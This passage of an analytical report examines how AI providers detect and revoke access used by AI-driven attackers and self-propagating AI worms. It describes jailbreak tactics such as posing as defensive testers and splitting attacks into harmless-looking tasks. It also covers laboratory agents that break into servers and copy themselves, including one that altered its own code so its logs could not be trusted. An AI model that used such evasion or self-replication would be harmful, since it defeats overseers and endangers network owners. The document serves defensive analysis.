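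A day later, the honeypot received a script to install software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The script seemed to be meant for camera servers. It came from a different address, but the agent's instructions also called for installing miners, so a link to the agent is plausible though uncertain.

The agent Symantec described is better classed as an automated attack tool than as a self-propagating agent, because the published accounts describe no step in which it copies itself to a new machine. It was supposed to find machines, infect them, install miners and reinfect machines it had already compromised, some of which sounds like a worm. But the infected machines would only mine cryptocurrency or join a botnet, while the agent and its instructions stayed with the operator.

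Shutting down the operator's computer would stop the agent Symantec studied from looking for new victims, though the miners would keep running. With a worm, every infected machine could continue the attack. But the agent was already looking for its own supply of reasoning, one of the three things a self-propagating agent needs. Symantec found no new techniques in it, but warned that combining familiar ones in a single agent lets less skilled people run large attacks.

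### What is left of the chokepoint

The provider's model may still refuse a request made with a stolen key. The operators Symantec caught evidently expected refusals, because they wrote long instructions to overcome commercial models' safeguards and presented password theft as normal programming work.

The provider may learn of a theft before anyone else does. The security company Trend Micro gives an example in its timeline of a breach at the web host Vercel. One Vercel customer wrote that OpenAI warned him about a leaked key on 10 April 2026, nine days before Vercel announced the breach. Only his account supports this, but it is plausible because providers and others scan automatically for leaked keys.

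A cancelled key may keep working for a while. The Next Web reports that the security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. That delay would hardly matter to a reseller, but an agent making one call every three seconds could make 460 more calls. The time before anyone notices the theft is usually a bigger problem, as the bill of nearly $1 million suggests.

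When an attacker has many keys, revocation works best if providers cancel keys faster than the attacker finds new ones. Even if only one company does this, it can keep the attacker from using its models, which may be the best available.

An exposed open-weight model has no provider to call, and it might not refuse harmful requests. The models that the tool in Sysdig's case requested included a version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed. The server's owner could close it in minutes but, as Clark points out, would see only an open port and a busier machine, with no sign of an attack.

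Internet and hosting companies can warn the owners of these servers, and disconnect servers whose owners don't respond. Ollama's developers could require a password whenever an owner makes a server public, which would protect even owners who never think about security. Both measures are slower than revoking a stolen key, and existing servers would stay open until their owners installed the new version of Ollama.

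Decoy servers, or honeypots, restore some of the lost visibility, because an attacker looking for free models can't easily tell a honeypot from a careless owner's server. A honeypot can also keep an agent from getting useful answers. But its operators see only the requests that reach it, and the attacker can switch to a real server as soon as the honeypot fails to help.

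## What providers can detect and shut off

Providers regularly catch attackers who use their models, and they can cancel a key or an account quickly once they decide to. Finding the attacker and working out what to cancel takes longer. In cases that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published since 2025, attackers often had access for weeks, and some returned within days of a ban. These attackers were mostly people directing campaigns, and none of the cases was an outbreak of a self-propagating agent. Whether the same response would contain such an agent depends on how fast it spreads and how easily its copies find new access.

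### From the first warning to a ban

To respond to an attack, a provider has to notice it, investigate, find the other accounts involved, cut off access, and warn the victims and other companies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes these steps in the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it says is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and the agent did 80–90% of the work.

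The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, banning accounts as it found them. Banning the first account immediately may alert the attacker, who may then move before the provider has found the rest. A provider that waits may learn more about the attacker, but the attack continues in the meantime.

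Anthropic also notified affected organisations and the authorities. Victims need a warning because banning the attacker doesn't undo what the attacker has already done. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent created a hidden user account in a victim's database, and that account would have kept working after the ban. Anthropic later improved its classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of harmful use.

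These agents can attack many victims in ten days. In Anthropic's examples, the agent took one to four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, and two to six hours to search a database and copy the valuable parts. At ten hours per victim, an attacker working on one victim at a time could get through 24 in ten days, and GTG-1002 worked on several at once. The bans along the way presumably slowed it down, but the campaign was already under way when Anthropic noticed it and the ten days began.

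### What a provider can see

The text of the requests is the most obvious evidence. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the rest of the group's campaign.

Providers can also use text to connect separate sessions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found propaganda operators who had reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A worm's copies would probably reuse their instructions too, because a scaffold sends them with every call. Once a provider had recognised one copy, it could search for the same instructions in requests from other accounts.

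Providers often can't identify misuse from the text of a conversation alone. A question about breaking into a computer may come from a student in a hacking contest or, as Google found, from an attacker posing as one. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the apps' users believed they were talking to humans.

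A provider can also look at the pattern of requests. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests per second, faster than a person could type. Much more data went into the model than came out as text, and Anthropic could tell from this that the agent was analysing stolen files and not just answering questions. Legitimate coding agents also work quickly and read a great deal, so this pattern is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

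Providers can use account records to find out who is behind the requests. One account that Anthropic examined had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator, a reseller, had logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Providers can also check billing records for payment details shared by several accounts, or for a sudden jump in a customer's spending, which may mean someone has stolen a key.

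Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers also study the network data linked to software that pools many accounts behind one address. Legitimate developers use it too, but when providers recognise this software, they know that one account's requests may come from many people.

Finally, people outside the company may notice misuse first. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. A small clue can also lead to a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank with its own website and a country ranking that favoured Russia.

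### SesameOp, a case that needed an outside tip

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating a break-in at an organisation where the intruders had been active for several months. The team found a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains that the backdoor received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants and store their instructions and messages on OpenAI's servers. The attackers left encrypted commands there. The backdoor collected them, ran them on the victim's machine and posted the encrypted results in the same place.

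SesameOp used OpenAI's service without giving a model any task, so OpenAI had no suspicious prompt to refuse and no generated code to inspect. The stored messages were unreadable without the attackers' keys. The account had also made only a limited number of API calls, so its volume probably didn't stand out.

After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an API key and its account. This was possible because the backdoor had a single key built in, much like the malware that SentinelOne calls brittle. Microsoft does not say when OpenAI disabled the key, but it was between the discovery in July and the publication of the findings on 3 November.

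Cancelling the key closed one communication channel. The intruders had also placed other malicious programs inside the victim's network. OpenAI could do nothing about those, so Microsoft's team had to find and remove them.

SesameOp also shows how a victim can notice activity that a provider misses. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on an organisation's computers connect to OpenAI's API, and on how many days. A chat application on that list would be normal, but an obscure system utility that contacts OpenAI every day would be worth investigating, even though the provider sees only routine traffic from a valid account.

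### How long attackers keep their access

Most published reports give only part of the timeline. The table shows what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about seven cases. Three of them involve a reseller or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers or reasoning. These three are relevant because their operators had the money and motive to keep coming back.

| Case | Known timing | What happened next |
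|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google found it in early June 2025 and had disabled its assets by 5 November | No return reported |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days after noticing the campaign | No return reported |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group | Used one stolen key for about three weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to them |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Used stolen keys for a month in spring 2026 | No return reported |
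| Distillation campaign against OpenAI | Active by the first week of July 2026; OpenAI announced the disruption on 30 September | No return reported |
| Reselling platform used by virologists | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | The operator was back within days |
| Distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba | Observed from May to July 2026 | Moved to a second set of accounts after a ban |

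Some of these periods may overstate the delay. Google may have disabled PROMPTFLUX's assets within days of finding it and waited until November to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, at most about 13 weeks before the announcement, but OpenAI could have cut the campaign off much earlier.

The stolen keys give a clearer measure, because Anthropic reports how long the attackers used them. The ShinyHunters affiliates had one company's key for three weeks and used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service and continue an attack on a charity. A provider that took that long to find a stolen key would be too late to stop almost any worm. The hacktivist, apparently one person, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

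Providers can respond much faster when they already know what to look for. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, which Google's systems recognised in real time. Anthropic first learned of the virologists' platform because a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. These automatic checks take seconds. Responses take days or weeks when a person has to decide what a series of ordinary-looking requests means when taken together.

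Cancelling a key stops one copy of the malware or one group of copies. Investigating the malware can also help a provider refuse similar requests from any key. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google strengthened both its classifiers and the Gemini model itself to do this. If a model refuses a type of request, an attacker who steals a new key for that model still gets no help. But this works only for requests that look harmful, and HONESTCUE's requests did not.

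The last two rows of the table show how well a determined operator can survive bans. Anthropic believes that people affiliated with Alibaba used a first set of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign sent almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. When Anthropic banned the first set, the traffic soon moved to a second set.

Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Some of the accounts in the second set also carried requests from other companies, which suggests that their operators were selling access to several customers. A criminal who writes a worm is unlikely to have Alibaba's resources, but could buy access from the same resellers.

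### Finding leaked keys first

Providers can prevent some of this abuse by cancelling leaked keys before anyone misuses them. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, scans public projects for text that looks like an API key and sends matches to the companies that issue those keys. Each company checks whether the key is genuine and still active, then cancels it or warns the owner.

Attackers run the same kind of search. One ShinyHunters affiliate rented ten servers, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys. His software tested what it found and sent the working ones to a Telegram group in real time, according to Anthropic. The hacktivist had built a scanner for public containers, which are packaged programs that developers share online. Because people like these are also looking for exposed keys, a provider needs to act quickly once a key is public.

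Scanning for exposed keys has to cover many places to work well. Anthropic lists public code, mobile apps, containers, websites and chatbots among the places where its customers have exposed their keys. A programme that checks only new code on GitHub would miss a key in an app published last year.

PromptSteal was working in a live campaign in July 2025 with keys from the 2023 leak, so at least one of them had probably stayed valid for two years because nobody cancelled it.

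Automatically cancelling a key is the fastest response, but it can break a customer's product without warning. If the provider sends an email instead, the key keeps working until somebody reads it. Immediate cancellation seems better for keys already on a public website, because strangers are probably testing them and the owners will have to replace them anyway.

Scanning can't find keys that never appear in public. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from inside companies they had broken into. A different thief tricked visitors to a fake AI service into installing a program that copied their login sessions. If a victim reset the account, the program sent the thief any new session too, so revoking the stolen sessions helped only briefly.

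### Limits, and what providers can do about them

Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off its owner, and the provider can't always tell which requests are the thief's. The hacktivist's requests reached Anthropic mixed in with the normal traffic of the keys' owners. So a provider could hesitate to cancel a key, especially if its evidence is weak.

The provider can also respond more gently by refusing only the suspicious requests, lowering the key's request limit, or calling the owner, who usually knows whether their company is supposed to be scanning other people's networks. Customers can reduce the damage in advance by using a separate key for each product, so that losing one key doesn't stop every product. Gentler measures take longer or let some of the attack through, so against a fast-moving worm, a provider might reasonably decide that interrupting service to a few thousand customers for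 an hour does less harm.

Privacy agreements are a second limit. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. These customers may have good reasons, such as confidential medical or legal work. But if an attacker uses one of these accounts, an investigator who learns of the attack days later can't read what the attacker asked.

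The virologists' platform, for example, served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and it used a zero-retention service that hid what they were asking. After Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform, users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. The platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts without this protection, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about them.

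A provider can still run a classifier on such requests as they arrive, because checking a request doesn't require keeping it. It also keeps some account and payment records. But it loses the ability to piece together a series of harmless-looking requests later, as Anthropic did to understand GTG-1002. Anthropic argues that providers need at least basic data retention to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. The argument seems just as strong for agents that can break into computers, though retention would also create a store of sensitive data that thieves or governments might want.

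Resellers and cloud platforms cause a related problem because they stand between the provider and the user. The provider sees the reseller's account, which mixes one customer's attack with many other customers' work. If it bans the reseller, it cuts them all off. That may be right for a business that runs on stolen keys, but a legitimate cloud platform could have thousands of innocent customers, so the provider needs the platform's help to find the attacker.

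This cooperation does happen. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the virologists' requests. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could identify behind Xanthorox, the hacking toolkit that secretly ran on Gemini and other companies' models, but it could not disable the parts that ran elsewhere.

The last limit is that each provider sees only its own part of an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that they may use different models at different stages of the same operation.

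Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that any one company may have too little data to recognise such an attack. They mention a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers combined OpenAI's models with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic might each have seen only part of the attack.

The researchers propose a common format for security alerts, so that one company can immediately use another's warning. They also propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud platforms and others would pool what they know about malicious agents and coordinate their responses. Companies already share some findings informally. For example, after discovering the dating apps, Anthropic notified the other AI companies whose models the operators were using.

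A standing exchange between providers would probably be most useful against self-propagating agents that call hosted models. If one provider recognised a worm's instructions, it could send the others a description within minutes, and they could search their own traffic before the worm switched to them. The exchange would have to avoid passing on customers' private data, and it would need members in several countries to deal with programs like ClosedQuorum.

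Even without cooperation, a provider with strong safeguards may force attackers to use worse models. Anthropic describes a researcher who did all of their work on dangerous forms of bird flu with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers protected the stronger ones. People at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking abilities from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

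Defenders of the chokepoint argue that each obstacle hinders the attacker, and these cases support them. The setback is smaller than it sounds, though, because the second company's model was also among the best available. An attacker who can choose between several providers will be limited mainly by the least careful one.

### How much revocation would stop a worm

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many copies of a worm a provider would have to disable. Suppose each infected machine, or host, infects *R* others in one cycle and then stops spreading the worm. Without defence, each generation of infected hosts is *R* times as large as the one before.

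Now suppose that in every cycle, revocation disables a share *c* of the new copies before they can infect anything. Only the remaining share, 1 − *c*, can spread, so each generation is *R*(1 − *c*) times as large as the last. The outbreak shrinks if

*R*(1 − *c*) < 1, which is the same as *c* > 1 − 1/*R*.

The provider has to disable more than a third of the copies if *R* = 1.5, more than half if *R* = 2, and more than four fifths if *R* = 5. It never has to find every copy, which is encouraging because it will always miss some.

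Delay is more of a problem. With *R* = 2, one infected host leads to 32 in the fifth generation and 1,024 in the tenth. If the provider then starts to disable 60% of the copies in each generation, every new generation is 0.8 times the size of the last and the outbreak slowly dies out. Before it does, it infects another four hosts for each one in the generation when the provider started. A provider that starts after five generations therefore faces about 128 further infections, and one that starts after ten faces about 4,096.

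How much time this allows depends on the cycle length. Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002. Assuming for simplicity that it banned nobody until the end, a worm that needed two days per cycle would have reached its fifth generation, with 32 hosts, in that time. At one day per cycle it would have reached 1,024 hosts, and at 12 hours more than a million. A real worm would run out of vulnerable machines long before it infected a million, and somebody would notice. But halving the cycle length hurts defenders far more than a modest improvement in *c* helps them.

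The share that a provider can disable also depends on whose access the worm uses. If every copy uses the worm author's key, *c* goes from zero to 100% when the provider cancels that key. If the copies share ten stolen keys equally, the provider must cancel at least six to get above half. If every copy uses a key found on its own host, the provider has to identify the copies one by one or recognise something they have in common, such as their instructions.

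Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that *R* stays constant, although it would fall as owners patched their machines or the worm ran out of targets. It also assumes that the provider revokes a copy's key before the copy spreads. A provider that cancels the key after the copy has infected its two new hosts has protected nobody from that copy, even if the cancellation improves the provider's statistics.

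The most doubtful assumption is that disabled copies do not regain access. If a quarter of them find another key in time to spread, a provider that disables 60% of copies stops only 45%. With *R* = 2, each generation would then be 1.1 times the size of the last, and the outbreak would grow again. The provider would have to disable more than two thirds of the copies to bring it back under control.

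Attackers already replace their access this way. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who stole API keys for several AI providers from a company that evaluates AI products. His attack then switched automatically from his own keys to the stolen ones, and he went on to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. This was not a worm, because he directed the campaign himself. However, a self-propagating agent could also steal keys from its victims and switch to them as it spread.

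A provider can refuse the worm's requests whichever API key they come with, but this is only a partial solution. If a copy moves to another provider, that provider has to recognise it too. If it switches to a model running on the infected machine, no provider receives its requests.

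## What changes when the model runs locally

Researchers have built worms in the laboratory that run their own models, and in 2026 one spread through most of a test network. The tests that covered every step from breaking in to producing a working copy used data-centre hardware and targets with planted flaws. For now, the size of the models, their mistakes and a shortage of suitable machines limit what such a worm could do. The owners of machines and networks also still have most of their usual defences.

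### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues reported testing whether a small open-weight model could direct a worm through a network of many kinds of machines. They used a model published in 2025, which they do not name, compressed to fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, and gave it no extra training.

The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines that ran various versions of Linux and Windows and imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each had at least one planted weakness. Some of these weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were careless settings such as default passwords. The researchers started the worm on a single attacking machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

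On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for 5.1 generations on average and for seven in the two longest chains. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. The worm controlled 70% of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 62%.

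Individual attacks failed more often than these totals suggest. The model found the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%. In two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code. Retries made up for this, since any copy of the worm could attack a machine that had resisted an earlier one. Blocking the first attempt doesn't make a machine safe, although repeated failures give a monitoring system more to detect.

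Once the worm had control of a machine, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time. The researchers had written dedicated tools for this step because the model made too many errors without them, so the figure partly reflects those tools. They argue that weak surrounding software, more than model size, held small models back in earlier tests. If so, a model that anyone can download may be more dangerous than those tests suggested. But the Toronto team has withheld its software, so a criminal who downloads the model doesn't get it.

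Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about them, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, it had a document with public instructions to follow. The result matters mostly for patching, because an old model may be able to use a new flaw.

The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other monitoring, which made it easier for the worm to spread. The researchers also deliberately left out any attempt to hide the worm, which would have made it easier to catch on a monitored network. Every machine was vulnerable, so the test can't show how well the worm would spread on a network where only one machine in 50 is vulnerable.

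### Where the worm's reasoning came from

Five of the 33 machines represented GPU servers. The worm was designed to capture these servers so that its copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, could send queries to them. If one server goes offline, the queries go to another.

In the 15 main runs, however, a shared pool of laboratory GPUs answered all the queries, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. They tested separately whether the worm could capture real GPU machines, and 22 of 32 attempts ended with a working model and a new copy of the worm. Both parts of the design worked, but no seven-day run tested them together. Guan and colleagues think the shared pool did not raise the number of machines the worm eventually reached, but acknowledge that it may have made the spread faster. If a real worm started with one GPU, many copies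 would have to wait for that GPU to answer their queries.

Even with the laboratory's GPUs, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. It needed hundreds of model calls for each target. The number of infected machines rose fairly steadily and then levelled off, without the repeated doubling that makes worms so dangerous. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether the worm would have grown faster on a larger one.

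### Copying a complete model

Earlier studies had tested parts of this process. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave 32 AI systems ten chances each to make a running copy of themselves. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

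These systems did not have to break in, because the researchers had given them access to the target. The study therefore measured how well the systems could copy and set up software, not whether they could spread. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent that calls a hosted model still depends on the provider.

That year, UK AISI ran its RepliBench tests on five frontier models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks. This is compatible with the Fudan result, since making a copy on a machine you have been given is much easier than obtaining the machine.

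Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in by having several generations of hosted models attack a vulnerable server and install a copy of Qwen there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 in November and 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026.

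Most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 of its runs but got the copied model to answer in only six. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing and configuring the software. Legitimate customers also want models to do this kind of systems administration, so models will probably keep getting better at it even if developers try to prevent hacking.

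Open-weight models copied themselves less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48. In one demonstration, the smaller model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene again.

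Each server in that chain had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers made sure the agent knew the address of the next target. On the open internet, an attacker's agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle to such an outbreak.

In another of their tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, with each stage starting from an earlier success. A chain that had to complete all three stages without a retry would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. This isn't a forecast, because a real worm could retry and the targets had different flaws. But it is a reason not to assume that a worm that has completed a chain once would usually succeed.

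### Worms on household devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic considered whether a worm could run without data-centre GPUs. Smart ovens, TV boxes and similar devices have little computing power, but there are a great many of them. Landymore (2026) points out in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* that some manufacturers are dubious and many owners have not secured their home networks.

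In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers ran one of Google's Gemma models across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Landymore reports that each box had 4 gigabytes of memory. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model among those in the study. A model of that size is far too large for one such box.

In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. An AI worm might work out how to use an unfamiliar device by itself. This would be an advantage over older malware for smart devices, whose authors have to prepare for each type in advance.

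Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. The more capable open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that they did so in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. No model in the study was both capable enough to replicate and small enough to run on the devices.

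Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a small model would still have to get past the security steps that the tests left out. Zhou and Freeman are estimating when such a worm might become possible, not predicting an outbreak by that date.

They expect a worm on these devices to take days to double in size. If it doubled every three days, the number of infected devices would grow a thousandfold in 30 days and a millionfold in 60, as long as it kept finding new devices to infect. That is slow for a worm, and would give manufacturers and internet companies some time to respond. But during the first few weeks, when stopping it would be easiest, there might be too few infected devices for anyone to notice.

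The table compares the studies.

| Study | Did the agent have to break in? | Where the copied model ran | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | No, it had access to the target | Virtual environment on a laboratory server | 11 of 32 systems made a working copy |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Yes, through one easy flaw per target | Servers with data-centre GPUs | 81% success for the best hosted model and 33% for the best open-weight one |
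| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes, through many kinds of flaw | Laboratory GPUs in the main runs; captured GPU machines in a separate test | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines on average; 22 of 32 GPU captures succeeded |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Some security steps were absent | Cheap household devices, in one part of the study | No model was both small enough and capable enough |

### What a local model needs

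A model has to fit in a machine's memory to run at a useful speed. Its size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a large data-centre GPU but not on a gaming card. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to about 13.5 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At the same compression, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of one of Anthropic's TV boxes.

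Several devices can split a model too large for any one of them, but they have to exchange data over the network for every token the model produces, which is much slower than moving data within one GPU.

An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the record of an attack quickly becomes long. Guan and colleagues describe small models losing track of a password they had found earlier because it was no longer in the text they could process. The researchers wrote software to store such findings and return them to the model when needed.

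Moving the model takes time too. Transferring the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would take about 16 minutes over a fast office or data-centre connection of one gigabit per second, and more than a day over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second.

Sceptics expect transfers of this size to attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents moved the files in more than one way. Whether the transfers stand out probably depends on the victim. An AI company may move files this large every day, but a hospital that suddenly sent 119 gigabytes between two servers would have good reason to investigate. The Toronto design also needs fewer large transfers, because only the captured GPU machines receive the model.

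Those machines are still fairly scarce. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory for their model. They base this on data-centre revenue of about $472 billion and prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Their estimate may be somewhat high, because those figures give 12 to 19 million GPUs and the revenue includes networking equipment.

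Even an accurate count of GPUs would exaggerate the number of possible targets. One server often holds several, and many GPUs are in the data centres of large cloud companies with professional security teams. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. On the Toronto network, 5 of the 33 machines represented GPU servers, which is probably more than most offices have.

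An attacker could rent the first machine cheaply. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU that can run the 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or at most $336 for a week. The shortage of GPUs would therefore stop few people from starting a worm, but it would limit how many copies could run the model themselves once the worm spread.

### How far small models trail hosted ones

In the most direct comparison, Air and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that fits on a single GPU. It succeeded 33% of the time, while Opus 4.6 reached 81%. The Qwen model did better than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released six months before the study, so on this one task it was only months behind the best hosted models tested.

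The comparison probably overstates the small model's relative ability, though. It had to install only itself, on one GPU, and left the copying to a second agent that could start afresh. The hosted models had to install the much larger Qwen model, which needs two GPUs, and did everything in one session. The samples were also small. GPT-5.4 matched the small Qwen model's 33% success rate, but with 12 successes in 36 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

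There is better evidence that small models are improving. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs. Its successor, which has the same number of parameters and needs the same hardware, produced one in 4 of 31 runs.

Zhou and Freeman's results are less favourable to small models, even though they came five months later. One likely reason is that their tests involved cheap devices, which are harder to run a model on than a server with a large GPU. Whether a model is good enough may therefore depend on the kind of target.

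For a worm that attacks neglected machines, the gap between small and hosted models may not matter much. The Toronto worm used a 2025 model that often wrote faulty code, but it still spread because its targets were easy and it could keep trying. On a well-defended network, it would more often need to find an unusual route or avoid repeating a mistake, so a stronger model should help more.

Defenders can also benefit from the gap between hosted and local models. Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI to search their own networks for weaknesses before an attacker does. A company can use the best hosted model for this, while a local worm is limited to models that fit on captured hardware. This advantage helps little if the company takes months to fix the weaknesses the model finds.

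The Toronto team wanted to show that its worm could work without stolen API keys, so it did not let the worm use them. The team notes that a future worm could use both stolen keys and a local model. If a provider then cancelled the keys, the worm would lose access to a better model but could continue with the local one.

### Is it a new kind of threat?

Many experts think coverage of these studies exaggerates the findings. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the Palisade agent is "more a worm with a planner attached". Landymore calls Anthropic "no stranger to dramatic and doomy proclamations". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems.

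The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects more specific objections from critics, who say that Anthropic's tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the experiments did not show self-replication. They have a good point about the household devices, since running a model across 15 TV boxes does not show that it could take over another one. But the objection does not apply to all local models, because the small Qwen model had already broken into servers, copied itself and continued from the copies.

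Casanova-Mazet's description is also fair, but the planner makes a difference because the machines in the Toronto network had many different flaws, and the worm had to work out which one each machine had. A conventional worm with a large collection of ready-made attacks might have infected many of the same machines, and much faster. Guan and colleagues reply that such a collection doesn't help much with careless settings, which differ between sites and often take several clues to recognise.

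David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American and urged researchers to develop countermeasures quickly. His advice is reasonable even if an outbreak is not close, because better patching and divided networks take years to put in place. They would also help against ordinary attackers, even if no AI worm ever appeared.

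### What disappears with the provider

When the model runs locally, defenders lose every measure a provider could take, such as refusing requests or comparing instructions across accounts. The attacker also leaves no payment record with a provider and does not have to worry about a victim noticing a large bill for model use.

Open-weight models come with some safety training. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its first 124 tasks in the Palisade study. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and noted that further training can remove them. The attacker can also retry as often as they like without anyone seeing the failed attempts, whereas repeated refusals on a hosted model may lead the provider to investigate. If the developer later releases a safer version, copies already downloaded stay as they are.

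Investigators lose the provider's logs and have to rely more on evidence from the infected machines, which can be misleading. The Toronto worm sometimes changed its own code, so the researchers did not trust its logs and checked each machine directly. But a captured GPU server may hold evidence that would otherwise be with the provider, including the model and the instructions it received. If weaker machines sent their queries to that server, its records might identify them.

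### Defences that remain

Patching works the same way whether the worm's model is hosted or local. The calculation for revocation still applies, but uses the share of machines the worm can no longer enter instead of the share of copies a provider disables. A machine counts only if the worm has no way in, so fixing one flaw does not help if a default password remains in place.

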